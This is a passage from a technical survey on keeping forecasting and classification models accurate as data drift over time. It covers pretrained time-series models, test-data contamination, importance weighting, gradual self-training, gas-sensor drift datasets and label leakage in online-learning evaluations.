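Neural networks add a further difficulty because different parameters can produce the same predictions. For example, a small network might add the outputs of two units. The first multiplies the input by 1, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by 1 again. The second does the same with −1 in place of 1. The sum equals the input. Swapping the units doesn't change the predictions, but averaging the parameters of the original and swapped networks sets them all to zero, so the averaged network always predicts zero. Parameters from separate training runs can differ in this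 way even if the data haven't changed, so a line through them may be meaningless.

DDG-DA, a method published in 2022, instead predicts the data distribution, which avoids comparing the parameters of different networks. It learns from past changes how to weight old periods so that the weighted data resemble those of the next period, then trains an ordinary forecasting model on them. This is similar to the adaptive sampling of Masserano and colleagues, but it tries to match the next period rather than the latest one. Reweighting can only recombine past data, so if b has varied between 1 and 1.5, no weighting will produce a model with b = 2.

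Early evidence on whether such training methods help came from classification tasks. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared 13 methods on six tasks, including classifying school portraits, satellite images, hospital records and news headlines. On average, models trained the ordinary way scored 11.5 percentage points lower on later data than on data from the training period. No method was consistently better than ordinary training. For example, a method that aligns features across periods raised the score for predicting deaths in hospital from 72.9 to 78.0, but lowered accuracy in classifying research papers by subject from 45.9 to 42.3 percent.

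The way Yao and colleagues chose settings may have put some methods at a disadvantage. They validated on a random part of the data from each training period, so there was no time gap between training and validation. As with Cai and Ye's tables, settings that do well without a gap may not be the best when there is one.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, tested the prediction of future parameters directly. They updated language models month by month on news articles, starting each update from the previous month's parameters to keep successive versions comparable, and tested each version on the following 12 months. They also used four of the Wild-Time datasets. The methods included averaging past versions, shrinking all the parameters of the latest version towards zero, and extending the latest change:

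predicted parameters = latest + α × (latest − previous).

None of the methods consistently beat the latest version. Averaging usually made results worse, and so did extending the latest change. Shrinking the parameters helped on the news articles but not on the Wild-Time datasets. In one experiment, Madaan and colleagues chose α using future data, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The best value was often below one and sometimes negative. A negative value means that the best parameters lay in the opposite direction to the latest change.

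These tasks used text and images, so the results don't rule out that extrapolation could work in forecasting. A regression with a few well-estimated coefficients avoids the problem of interchangeable units, and a trend in one coefficient may have a known cause, such as the spread of air conditioning. Without a known cause, it is hard to improve on the latest model by extrapolating.

### What pretrained forecasters change

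A pattern that is new in one series may resemble something a time-series foundation model learned from another. Such a model infers the habits of one city's electricity users from the lookback window each time instead of storing them, so its age matters less. It can still fail when the window lacks the relevant information, as on the Saturdays in the traffic tests.

In *TimeRFT*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared a small pretrained model, Moirai-MoE, with three networks trained from scratch on each of eight datasets. When the networks could use only 5 percent of the training data, the pretrained model, without further training, had a lower squared error than all three on seven datasets. When the networks could use all the training data, the pretrained model had the lowest error on only three. Its advantage is therefore greatest for a series with a short history, or one in which a recent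 break has made most of the history irrelevant.

Fine-tuning, which here means further training on the older part of each series, usually helped. The table gives squared errors for four of the datasets when all the training data was used.

| Dataset | Pretrained only | Best network trained from scratch | Ordinary fine-tuning | TimeRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic | 4.186 | 2.922 | 2.421 | 2.032 |
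| Electricity transformers | 10.909 | 5.328 | 5.411 | 4.900 |
| Weather in Jena | 9.891 | 10.859 | 9.158 | 8.996 |
| European electricity load | 22.832 | 18.789 | 5.379 | 3.767 |

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the recorded outcomes more probable. When data is limited, the model can also learn accidental features of the training period. On the Jena weather data, fine-tuning with 20 percent of the training data raised the error from 9.891 to 10.253.

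TimeRFT instead fine-tunes a pretrained model with reinforcement learning. The model generates eight forecasts for each window, and the method scores them on accuracy and on how well their fluctuations match the real ones. Training then makes the better forecasts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The method skips windows that the pretrained model already predicts well or predicts very badly. On average, its squared error was 10 percent lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Selecting windows contributed more than any other component. In a separate set of runs on the European load data, removing this step raised the error from 3.98 to 4.95.

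Li and colleagues attribute the gains to better generalisation under temporal shift. However, their test windows come at the end of each series, and they measured only moderate differences between the training and test distributions within each dataset. The experiment doesn't show how the advantage changes as the gap gets longer.

### Whether the models had seen the test data

Comparisons like these are fair only if the pretrained model hasn't already learned from the test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists cases in which it had. One benchmark included three test datasets that several models had been pretrained on, and one study tested models on electricity data that all of them had trained on.

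Related series can leak information too. A model trained on road traffic from spring 2020 has already learned about the break caused by the lockdowns, even if its training data excludes the electricity series it must forecast. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, cite an earlier experiment in which adding correlated series from the test period to the training data changed a small transformer's error by about 12 percent on average.

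In their own study, Yang and colleagues measured how much a model gains from having trained on the exact series it is tested on. The published training files of Chronos, a family of pretrained forecasters, contain daily rainfall from some American gauges but not from others nearby. The researchers matched 299 stretches of rainfall from 2010 to 2014 with those files, day by day, and compared them with 300 stretches from the other gauges over the same years. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on, because their rainfall was harder to predict. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that training on a gauge's record gave an advantage of at most about 5 percent, or just under 6 percent when they allowed for nearby gauges recording the same storms.

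A second experiment helps explain why the advantage is small. The researchers added copies of particular series to the training data of six models and counted how many repetitions each model needed before it predicted those series noticeably better. Five needed between 8 and 80, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. They estimated that Chronos's original training had included each day of the rainfall records only about once. The limit doesn't apply to datasets that a model has trained on many times, or to series with more regular patterns than rain.

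An alternative is to test models only on data recorded after their release, but this brings back temporal shift. When Yang and colleagues tried it, rainfall from June 2024 onwards was easier to predict than rainfall from the same gauges in 2010–2014. The difference was almost 8 percent, more than the largest plausible effect of a model having seen the data in training. Comparing several models on the same new data avoids confusing the shift with a difference between models.

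*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) tests pretrained models on the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, using only hours after the models' release. Its main forecasts were still made after the outcomes were known, so a live benchmark like TS-Arena, which collects forecasts in advance, is stricter. *Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark for activity on GitHub, such as the number of code changes in a project. In its results up to 12 February 2026, pretrained models took the top four places, ahead of the statistical methods.

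The statistical methods were weak baselines, however, because they all did worse than always predicting zero. TimesFM, the best model, had a typical error 0.61 times that of predicting zero. The ratio was between 0.76 and 0.79 for the other pretrained models and above 1 for every statistical method, including 1.27 for a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. On a score for the whole range of predicted outcomes, even TimesFM was slightly worse than predicting zero, at 1.06. The comparison also didn't include a neural network trained specifically on GitHub data.

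The best pretrained model also depends on the series. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), another live benchmark, four of five pretrained models each had the lowest error of the five on two or three of ten series. When predicting visits to Wikipedia, the worst model had more than ten times the error of the best.

Live tests will show more about ageing the longer they run. In the first results of Garza and colleagues, the hourly forecasts began on 8 February 2026, four days before the cut-off. If the same frozen models stay in the benchmark for years alongside regularly retrained ones, the gap in accuracy between the two groups will show how much a pretrained forecaster loses with age.

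## Learning from unlabelled data collected during the gap

When the label is a separate measurement, such as a laboratory assay, months of unlabelled inputs can pile up during a gap. The case for training on these inputs rests on four premises:

1. Inputs from the gap resemble the inputs at the time of use more than the training inputs do.
2. The rule from input to label stays the same or changes slowly.
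3. The model's pseudo-labels, which are its own predictions used as if they were true labels, are accurate enough to learn from.
4. Training on the gap data does more good than spending the same computation on older labelled data.

Not every method needs all four. Importance weighting uses no pseudo-labels, but it requires a stable rule. Self-training can follow a slowly changing rule if its pseudo-labels are good.

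### Whether the gap resembles the period of use

Recent inputs often resemble future ones most, but seasonal patterns can make older inputs a closer match. Suppose a sensor's readings rise by 0.5 units a month as it ages and also follow an annual wave, which peaks 10 units above average in March and bottoms out 10 units below it in September. Readings next March will be 6 units above last March's but 23 units above those from the September in between. If the training data end last March and the gap runs from April to February, last March matches next March better than nine of the gap's eleven months do.

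A forecaster can check the resemblance without labels by using two-sample tests to compare the first inputs from the period of use with the gap data and with the training data. Testing the other assumptions requires at least some labels.

Even closely matched unlabelled data does not help if the model is already accurate on the new inputs. Corrales and Ríos Insua (2026), in *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation*, note that models are usually accurate only near their training data. Unlabelled data can therefore help most when the new inputs have moved far from the training data.

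### Importance weighting

Importance weighting trains on the old labelled examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the gap data. The weight of an example with input x is

w(x) = P_gap(x) / P_train(x),

the frequency of that input in the gap divided by its frequency in the training data. If hot days make up 20 percent of the training data and 70 percent of the gap data, each hot day gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 and each cold day gets 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

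The weights help a model that predicts the same demand every day. If average demand is 60 on hot days and 40 on cold ones, such a model predicts 44 when trained on the unweighted data. With the weights it predicts 54, the true average for the gap. A model with separate estimates for hot and cold days would gain nothing, because it predicts 60 and 40 whatever the weights.

Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which is (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 training days, this is 1,000²/2,562.5, or 390, a loss of 61 percent. With three independent variables that each shifted like the temperature, the effective sample size would be 6 percent of the original, and with ten it would be less than 0.01 percent. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, point out that the ratio of frequencies often grows exponentially with the number of variables. Reweighting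 also can't make up for conditions that are missing from the training data, just as it can't when estimating a model's error.

Importance weighting can make predictions worse under concept drift. Suppose rooftop solar panels spread during the gap and reduce metered demand on hot days from 60 to 40. Average demand in the gap is now 40. The unweighted model predicts 44 and is off by 4, while the weighted model still predicts 54 and is off by 14 because the weights emphasise the hot-day labels, which are out of date.

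### Gradual self-training

Self-training adapts a model by training it on pseudo-labels. Kumar and colleagues studied a version that moves through the gap one period at a time:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Use it to assign pseudo-labels to the inputs from the first period of the gap.
3. Train a new classifier on these pseudo-labels.
4. Repeat with the next period, always using the newest classifier to assign the labels.

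Suppose a vibration sensor gives readings of 0 to 4 on a healthy machine and 10 to 14 on a faulty one. The classifier's threshold is 7, midway between the two ranges. As the sensor ages, all readings rise by 2 a month. After six months, healthy machines read 12 to 16 and faulty ones 22 to 26, so the frozen classifier classifies every machine as faulty. Self-training on the sixth month alone can't fix this, because every pseudo-label would be "faulty".

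After one month, however, readings are 2 to 6 for healthy machines and 12 to 16 for faulty ones. The threshold of 7 still labels them all correctly, and a classifier trained on those labels has a threshold of 9, midway between the two groups. This threshold is still correct in the second month. Repeating this each month raises the threshold to 19 by the sixth month, without any errors.

The threshold moves only if training favours the widest possible margin, which is the distance from the threshold to the nearest reading. The old threshold of 7 produced the pseudo-labels, so it already agrees with all of them, and moving it can't improve accuracy on them. If it stayed at 7, it would begin to mislabel healthy machines in the second month, when their readings reach 8. Kumar and colleagues therefore use regularisation to keep a margin between the classes. They also convert each prediction to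 a definite label before training on it, because the old classifier would already be a perfect solution if the new one had to match its probabilities.

Self-training is limited in forecasting for the same reason. If a model predicts a number and is trained to minimise squared error, it already fits its own predictions perfectly, so retraining on them returns the same model. A penalty on large coefficients would only shrink them a little at every step. A forecaster of electricity demand therefore can't use self-training in this form, and nearly all the evidence for the method comes from classification.

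Kumar and colleagues tested gradual self-training on three tasks. The first used artificial clusters of points that moved over time. The second used handwritten digits. The labelled images were rotated by 0 to 5 degrees, the unlabelled ones by gradually larger angles, and the test images by 55 to 60 degrees. The third task was to classify the gender of American school students from their portraits, using 2,000 labelled portraits from 1905–1935, 14,000 unlabelled ones from 1935–1969, and 2,000 test portraits from 1969–1973. At each step, the researchers discarded the 10 percent of images with the least confident predictions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

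| Training | Artificial clusters | Rotated digits | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 47.7 | 31.9 | 75.3 |
| Self-training on the test period only | 49.6 | 33.0 | 76.9 |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 92.5 | 38.0 | 78.9 |
| Gradual self-training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 83.8 |

Self-training on all the unlabelled data at once used the same intermediate images as the gradual method, so most of the gain on the digits came from using the images in order. In separate runs, accuracy on the digits fell from 83.8 to 45.8 percent without regularisation, and to 44.1 percent when probabilities replaced definite labels.

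Of the three, only the portraits show real change over time, and the method was less impressive on them. A classifier trained on the early portraits was right about 98 percent of the time on others from the same years, but its accuracy had fallen by 1969. Gradual self-training recovered a little over a third of that loss.

### How errors build up from step to step

Each new classifier inherits the mistakes in its pseudo-labels and can add some of its own. Kumar and colleagues proved a limit on this for linear classifiers. After T steps, the loss is at most

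β^(T+1) × (α₀ + s), with β = 2/(1 − ρ/γ).

Here α₀ is the first classifier's loss on the labelled period, which counts points inside the margin γ as well as points on the wrong side of the boundary. The sampling error s shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of unlabelled examples per period, and ρ is the furthest that any point has to move in one step. The result requires ρ to be smaller than γ, the share of each class to stay constant, and some linear classifier to separate the classes well in every period.

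For the vibration sensor, ρ is 2 and γ is 3, so β is 6. Over six steps the multiplier is 6⁷, or about 280,000, so the bound allows a starting loss of one in a million to grow to 28 percent. If the starting loss is zero and data are unlimited, the loss stays at zero. Kumar and colleagues constructed cases where the loss grows exponentially, doubling every two steps, so the growth in the bound isn't just an artefact of the proof.

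Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, derived a bound that grows much more slowly. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the error after T steps is at most

ε₀ + TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT),

where ε₀ is the error on the labelled period and Δ is the average Wasserstein distance between neighbouring periods, or roughly how far the points move from one period to the next. TΔ is therefore the length of the whole path from the training period to the time of use. In this bound, each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it.

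This does not show that self-training is better than leaving the model alone, though. Wang and colleagues also prove that any fixed classifier's error changes by at most a constant times the distance between two distributions. The distance from the first distribution to the last can't exceed the length of the path between them, so a fixed classifier's error is also at most ε₀ plus a constant times TΔ, with no sampling terms. The reason to prefer small steps comes from Kumar and colleagues' margin condition, under which self-training can stay accurate where a fixed classifier gets everything wrong.

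Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a best number of steps. Each extra step adds sampling error (the term T/√n), but also gives the method more data in total, which reduces the last term. The best number depends on the hidden constants. If they all equalled 1 and the path had a fixed length, a single step would be best. In experiments on altered digits, portraits and a table of forest types, the error fell and then rose as the number of steps increased. A forecaster would have to find the best number by testing several on an earlier gap whose labels have since arrived.

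### When a break falls inside the gap

Gradual self-training works only if the individual inputs change in small steps. In another experiment with the digits, Kumar and colleagues replaced the slowly turning images with a changing mixture. The first unlabelled period contained almost only upright images, and each later period contained a few more that were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The overall distribution changed just as gradually, but no image was rotated by an intermediate angle. Gradual self-training reached 33.5 percent accuracy, hardly better than the 33.0 percent from self-training on the test period only.

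*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) calls such a changing mixture "gradual drift" and a smooth movement "incremental drift". Despite its name, gradual self-training suits only incremental drift. The spread of air conditioning can cause either, depending on what the forecaster models. Data on individual homes show gradual drift, because each home's response jumps on the day the owners install a unit. A city's total demand moves smoothly, so it shows incremental drift.

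An abrupt break shifts every input at the same time. If the vibration readings rise by 12 in a single month, the next pseudo-labels mark every machine as faulty, and all later classifiers learn from those wrong labels. Self-training can then be worse than leaving the classifier unchanged. Suppose a loose cable caused the jump and a technician fixes it two months later. The unchanged classifier immediately works again, but one trained on the wrong labels for two months may not recover.

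*Gradual Domain Adaptation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating artificial data to bridge a jump between distributions. Its method, GOAT, pairs points from before the jump with points from after it so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. It then generates data at intermediate positions between the paired points and runs gradual self-training through them. In the paper's tests, this clearly improved results when real intermediate data were scarce.

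Choosing the shortest pairing would work for the vibration sensor if all readings had risen by 12, because it would link the old healthy readings to the new lower group and the old faulty readings to the new upper group. But if only healthy machines had changed, from readings of 0–4 to 20–24, while faulty ones stayed at 10–14, the shortest pairing would still link the old healthy group to the new lower group. That group would now consist of faulty machines, so every label would be wrong. No amount of unlabelled data could reveal the mistake, because the same readings would appear if the labels were right, but inspecting a few machines would show which labels were correct.

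### New inputs or old labels

A method can also improve on a frozen model and still be a poor use of computing time. Csaba and colleagues tested this on four streams of images whose labels arrived a fixed number of steps late. The baseline was trained only on images whose labels had arrived. Its accuracy in predicting where a photograph was taken fell from 20.2 percent with no delay to 11.7 percent with a delay of 100 steps. The first ten steps of delay accounted for about half of that drop.

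The researchers then compared the baseline with 12 methods that also train on the newer, unlabelled images. Some used pseudo-labels, and others used self-supervised learning, in which a network learns, for example, to recognise that two altered copies come from the same image. The rest used test-time adaptation, which adjusts the model during use, based on incoming data.

Test-time adaptation commonly trains a classifier to be more confident about new inputs. According to Corrales and Ríos Insua, this assumes that the classifier starts out mostly right and that few inputs lie near the boundary between classes. The training target also depends on the classifier's output and changes whenever the classifier does, so training can become unstable or collapse.

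All methods had the same computing budget. Training on a batch of pseudo-labelled images alongside a labelled batch takes about twice as much computation as training on the labelled batch alone, so the baseline could make twice as many updates.

Csaba and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, which uses the new images only to choose among old ones:

1. Predict a label for each new image.
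2. Find the stored images whose true label matches that prediction.
3. Compare their features, meaning the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, with those of the new image.
4. Draw a training batch in which the most similar stored images are the most likely to appear, and train on their true labels.

The table shows the percentage of lost accuracy that each approach recovered at delays of 10, 50 and 100 steps. A negative number means the approach did worse than the baseline.

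| Images | Similar old examples | Pseudo-labels or self-supervision | Test-time adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo locations | 33, 19, 16 | −27, −2, −7 | −87, −44, −36 |
| Landmarks | 100, 93, 87 | −29, −27, −23 | −77, −67, −62 |
| Satellite images | 140, 67, 45 | close to 0 | −480, −227, −159 |
| School portraits | 1, 0, 0 | close to 0 | 4, 11, 11 |

Test-time adaptation and pseudo-labels each gained up to about two percentage points on the portraits, so Csaba and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that none of the 12 methods beat the baseline. The percentages for satellite images are uncertain because the paper gives two different figures for the accuracy lost at the longer delays.

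Choosing similar old examples is close to importance weighting, and both depend on the rule linking inputs to labels staying the same. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower has the same label every year, so an old photograph taken from a similar angle is as good as a new one. The portraits are harder because men's appearance changed greatly in the 1970s and the early portraits contained few examples of the new look.

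Some of the gain did not come from the unlabelled images. On landmarks, replacing the newest labelled images in each training batch with similar old ones raised accuracy by 8.5 to 9.1 points, but replacing them with random old images also helped considerably. The newest labelled images often show the same few places, and the baseline overfitted to them. That overfitting would also explain how the method could recover 140 percent of a loss.

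In the earlier portrait experiment, Kumar and colleagues gained 8.5 points from unlabelled portraits with a classifier that never received a label from after 1935. In the delay study, true labels kept arriving, and an extra update on a somewhat outdated real label was usually worth more than one on a fresh pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels are therefore more promising when labels have stopped altogether than when they are only late. Both studies used images, though, and in many time series the relationship between inputs and outputs changes more than a landmark's appearance does.

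### Evidence from factories and gas sensors

*Model adaptation and unsupervised learning with non-stationary batch data* (Das, Lade and Srinivasan, 2020) tests adaptation without labels on quality-control data from a factory. The data contains 27 measurements for each of 11,000 products, with a label marking each product as good or bad. The method labels the new products with the old classifier, fits a second classifier to those labels, and adjusts the estimated probabilities so that the two classifiers agree more closely. It repeats this up to ten times. The table gives the classification errors in percent for the factory data and two artificial datasets.

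| Data | Frozen | Adapted without labels | Retrained with labels | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial clusters | 4.10 | 3.10 | 2.20 | 53% |
| SEA, an artificial stream | 5.61 | 4.97 | 4.45 | 55% |
| Factory | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.40 | 40% |

The method recovered about half of the loss, but under favourable conditions. In all three cases the frozen classifier was still right at least 94 percent of the time, so its pseudo-labels were mostly correct. In the first dataset, one cluster moved directly away from the other, which made the classes easier to separate. The factory improvement of 0.18 percentage points is small in absolute terms, and would amount to only about 20 products even if all 11,000 had been in the test set.

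Das and colleagues assume that the inputs change whenever the rule does, and they changed the rule in the SEA data to match the change in the inputs. This is a weaker assumption than that the rule stays fixed, but a change in the inputs may not show how the rule has changed. For example, a hot summer can coincide with the spread of solar panels, but the temperatures contain no information about the panels.

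Chemical sensors provide a longer test. *Chemical gas sensor array dataset* (Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta, 2015) describes 13,910 recordings made over three years by exposing 16 metal-oxide sensors to six gases. The electrical response of such sensors drifts as they age and residues build up on them. The task is to identify the gas from 128 numbers that summarise each recording. The data come in ten batches, and the last, from month 36, follows a five-month pause in recording.

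The gases could still be distinguished from the sensor readings after the pause. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) page reports cross-validated accuracies of 98.9 to 100 percent for classifiers trained and tested within a single batch. Classifiers trained on the first ten months did far worse on the last batch. *Detecting Gas Vapor Leaks Using Uncalibrated Sensors* (2019) lists an accuracy of 39.7 percent for the ensemble of classifiers that the dataset's makers had proposed, 47.3 percent for a plain neural network and 54.3 percent for the best network. A domain-adaptation method, designed to transfer a model from one dataset to another, reached 46.1 percent. Guessing would give 17 percent. The adaptation method did not beat the plain network, but the models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the value of unlabelled data.

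Gradual self-training would have trouble with this dataset for two reasons. The pause leaves no intermediate recordings, so the method has to make one jump from month 30 to month 36. (The jump may be longer, because the repository's dates run from January 2007 to February 2011, which is 50 months instead of 36.) The mix of gases also changes, with no toluene in months 11 to 16 and 467 samples of it in months 17 to 20. A classifier that learned only from its newest pseudo-labels would get no examples of toluene for six months and could lose the ability to recognise it.

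The dataset also makes it hard to separate the effect of a gas from the effect of time. Monthly counts in *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) show that 525 of the second batch's 532 ammonia recordings come from month 10, while none of its 334 acetaldehyde recordings do. A classifier could learn to associate ammonia with the state of the sensors in month 10, which would raise its accuracy within the batch but cause errors in month 36. The fall in accuracy from nearly 100 percent to around 50 may therefore overstate how much drift harms a well-trained classifier.

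*Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this problem in a related 2013 dataset of 18,000 wind-tunnel recordings of ten gases by 72 sensors. The experimenters had recorded the gases in separate blocks, often weeks apart. A simple classifier learned to recognise when a recording took place, which let it name the gas with 94.3 percent accuracy from the first tenth of a second, although the gas entered the tunnel only 20 seconds later.

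Subtracting each recording's starting level, a standard correction for drift, didn't solve the problem. Accuracy was clearly above chance again after five seconds, well before the gas was released. Dennler and colleagues then used only the sensors with the least drift and three gases recorded close together in time. With the same correction, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 33 percent until the release, then rose to just over 60 percent. They list at least 17 publications whose results the flaw may have inflated. Their analysis doesn't cover the three-year drift dataset, but that dataset's monthly counts suggest a milder form of the same flaw.

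Researchers still rely on the older data. *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* (2024) uses the first two batches as its labelled data, and *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) compares a new method with the original ensemble on the same recordings. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch published a new twelve-month dataset in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (2025) because the few existing ones were partly outdated or lacked experimental detail.

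### Recent work on time series

Most work on adapting time-series classifiers without labels assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Source-Free Universal Domain Adaptation on Time Series Representations* (2026) explicitly assumes covariate shift, though it allows for classes that were absent from the training data. Most methods handle such classes by rejecting an input when a score crosses a fixed threshold. *Learning Compositional Transferability of Time Series for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) also assumes that only the inputs shift, and describes adaptation from unlabelled data alone as far less mature for time series than for images. Good results under this assumption are weak evidence that a method will work when the rule has changed during the gap.

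Forecasting has received less attention. *Time Series Domain Adaptation via Latent Invariant Causal Mechanism* (2025) compares a new method with ten existing ones at predicting the next 10 values from the last 30, on data that include electricity use and road traffic. In series like these, however, the labels are just later values, which soon arrive, so a forecaster would rarely need such a method. A harder problem in practice is how to use forecasts whose labels have only partly arrived.

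*NOMADD* (2026) does not use the gap data. It fits a separate classifier to each labelled period, measures how the boundary between the classes has moved, and extends that movement into the future. It damps the trend and shrinks the predicted change towards zero, which limits the error if the trend stops. Unlike importance weighting, it can follow a change in the relationship between inputs and labels when the input distribution stays the same, but only if the change continues in the direction it took before the gap.

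NOMADD chooses its settings by predicting later labelled periods from earlier ones, and a similar test on past data can check whether unlabelled data are worth using. The factory from the earlier examples could take a past year whose assays are complete, hide the labels from the last six months, and adapt its model using only the inputs from those months. It could then compare the adapted model with the frozen model and with one trained on the older labels for the same computing time. The test should cover several past gaps, including one with an abrupt change if the records contain any, because a method that tracks slow wear in a sensor can fail when someone replaces the sensor.

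## Updating a forecaster while the newest labels are missing

In plain forecasting, a complete label arrives H steps after the forecast, so a forecaster can go on training a model while using it. Researchers call this online learning. It keeps the training data recent, but however often the model trains, its newest complete example is at least H steps old. In the earlier example with H = 3, the newest complete example at time 8 is the forecast from time 5.

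### What the delay seems to cost

Zhao and Shen tried to measure how much this delay hurts forecasts by updating models in two ways. In the realistic version, the model took one training step at each time t on the newest complete example, from time t − H. In the no-delay version, it trained on the example from time t − 1, as if that label were already complete.

The experiments used five datasets: two sets of electricity transformer readings (ETTh2 and ETTm1), weather measurements, the electricity use of 321 customers (ECL) and road traffic. The three models were FSNet and OneNet, which were built for online learning, and PatchTST, a transformer model. Each model trained on the first 20 percent of a dataset and then kept updating. The forecast horizons were 24, 48 and 96 steps.

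Zhao and Shen report that honest updates gave 107 percent more squared error on average. That figure depends heavily on how the average is taken. The 45 percentage increases in their results have a mean of about 180 and a median of 59, because OneNet's increases are so large. The table shows PatchTST's squared errors on two of the datasets, including those of a frozen version.

| Dataset | Horizon | Frozen | Honest updates | No-delay updates | Penalty for honesty |
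|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 24 | 0.549 | 0.455 | 0.245 | 86% |
| ETTm1 | 48 | 0.726 | 0.598 | 0.240 | 149% |
| ETTm1 | 96 | 0.769 | 0.674 | 0.236 | 185% |
| ECL | 24 | 4.207 | 4.143 | 4.085 | 1% |
| ECL | 48 | 4.942 | 4.762 | 4.699 | 1% |
| ECL | 96 | 6.042 | 5.791 | 5.602 | 3% |

Zhao and Shen interpret the penalty as a sign of concept drift, with the data changing so much within H steps that the newest complete example is already out of date. They acknowledge that the no-delay version is impossible in practice because it uses future data, but the use of future data also undermines their interpretation. At time 8, the no-delay version trains with the values at times 8, 9 and 10 as its label, then has to predict those at 9, 10 and 11. The label therefore contains two of the three values it has to predict, and in general H − 1 of the H values.

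The errors on ETTm1 look like the result of such a leak. Predicting 96 steps should be harder than predicting 24. Both the frozen model and the model updated only with labels already available do get worse as the horizon grows, but the model updated without a label delay gets slightly better.

A large penalty can arise even when the rule doesn't drift. In a random walk, for example, the best forecast for every future step is always the last value. Suppose a model forecasts the next 24 steps as the last value plus a correction. Each update sets the correction to the average amount by which the last value was too low in one training example. If each step of the walk has variance σ², the mean squared errors are as follows.

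| Correction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None (frozen model) | 12.5σ² |
| From the newest complete example | 21.0σ² |
| From the no-delay example | 5.0σ² |

Delayed updates have 317 percent more error than no-delay updates, although both use the same update rule. Part of the difference comes from the leak, which lets the no-delay version beat the best forecast possible without leaked data. The rest is noise that the delayed version picks up from an uninformative example. PatchTST took small training steps instead of adjusting by each example's full error, so both effects were probably weaker there.

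The small penalty on ECL doesn't prove that electricity use was free of drift either. Updates without leaked labels reduced the frozen model's error by only 2 to 4 percent there. If updates barely change a model's forecasts, leaked labels can't improve them much.

Researchers could separate drift from leakage by updating the model on complete examples of different ages, such as those from t − H and t − 2H, and comparing the errors. Neither example's label overlaps with the values being forecast, so any difference in error would reflect the example's age.

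### What this means for FSNet and OneNet

FSNet adjusts the filters of a convolutional network using the gradients from recent updates (the directions in which its parameters should move to reduce the error). OneNet combines two forecasters and keeps changing the weight given to each. According to Zhao and Shen, the official code for both trains on the example from t − 1. Scores from that code therefore benefit from leaked labels and are not comparable with those of models that wait for their labels.

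The leak also changes which model looks best. OneNet had the lowest error of the three models on four of the five datasets with no-delay updates, but PatchTST had the lowest on all five when updates used only labels already available. On ETTh2 with a horizon of 96, removing the leak raised OneNet's error from 0.993 to 8.257, which is higher than the 6.178 of a PatchTST that was never updated.

FSNet's design may still have some value. On ETTm1 with a horizon of 24, its error was 0.763 when updated without leaked labels, compared with 1.015 for a similar convolutional network with ordinary updates. But this result supports a far weaker claim than the scores obtained with leaked labels seemed to support.

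*Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls the no-delay setting unfair and avoids it by forecasting only once every H steps, as OneNet did. The training labels then never overlap with the values being predicted. The drawback is that most forecasters issue a new forecast at every step, since the next few hours are easier to predict once they are close. Zhao and Shen's test also avoids the overlap but still forecasts at every step.

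### Estimating drift from the inputs

Although the newest labels are missing, the newest inputs are not. Zhao and Shen's own method, Proceed, uses them to guess how the model should change. At each time t, it works as follows:

1. Train the model for one step on the newest complete example, from time t − H.
2. Summarise that example, including its label, as a short list of numbers. A second small network summarises the current lookback window in the same way.
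3. Subtract the first list from the second. The result is an estimate of the drift since the training example.
4. Feed this estimate to another small network, which produces scaling factors for the model's parameters.
5. Make the forecast with the rescaled parameters, then undo the rescaling.

Proceed keeps its method small by rescaling parameters. It produces one factor for each input and each output of a layer, and multiplies each parameter by the two factors that apply to it. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 parameters but needs only 1,024 factors. Turning 100 numbers directly into changes for a million parameters would take a layer with 100 million weights.

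Zhao and Shen train these extra networks on shuffled history. In time order, neighbouring examples differ little, so the networks would have few large changes to learn from. After shuffling, one training batch may come from January and the next from August, and the networks learn which rescaling would have helped with each jump. Zhao and Shen hope that similar changes will recur even under new conditions. For example, demand may reach a record level, but a rise of that size may have occurred before at a lower level. A plot of the summaries for ETTm1 fits this idea, showing many unfamiliar conditions after the training period but far fewer unfamiliar changes.

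Proceed can only respond to changes that show up in the lookback window. Like the input-only tests for shift, it can't detect a change in the relationship between inputs and targets if the inputs stay the same.

On average, Proceed had 21.9 percent less error than frozen models, but the reduction was 42.3 percent for a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and only 12.9 percent for the transformer iTransformer and 10.3 percent for PatchTST. The frozen TCN was easy to improve on. Its error on ECL was about 58, and ordinary updates using only the labels available at the time cut that to between 6 and 11 without Proceed.

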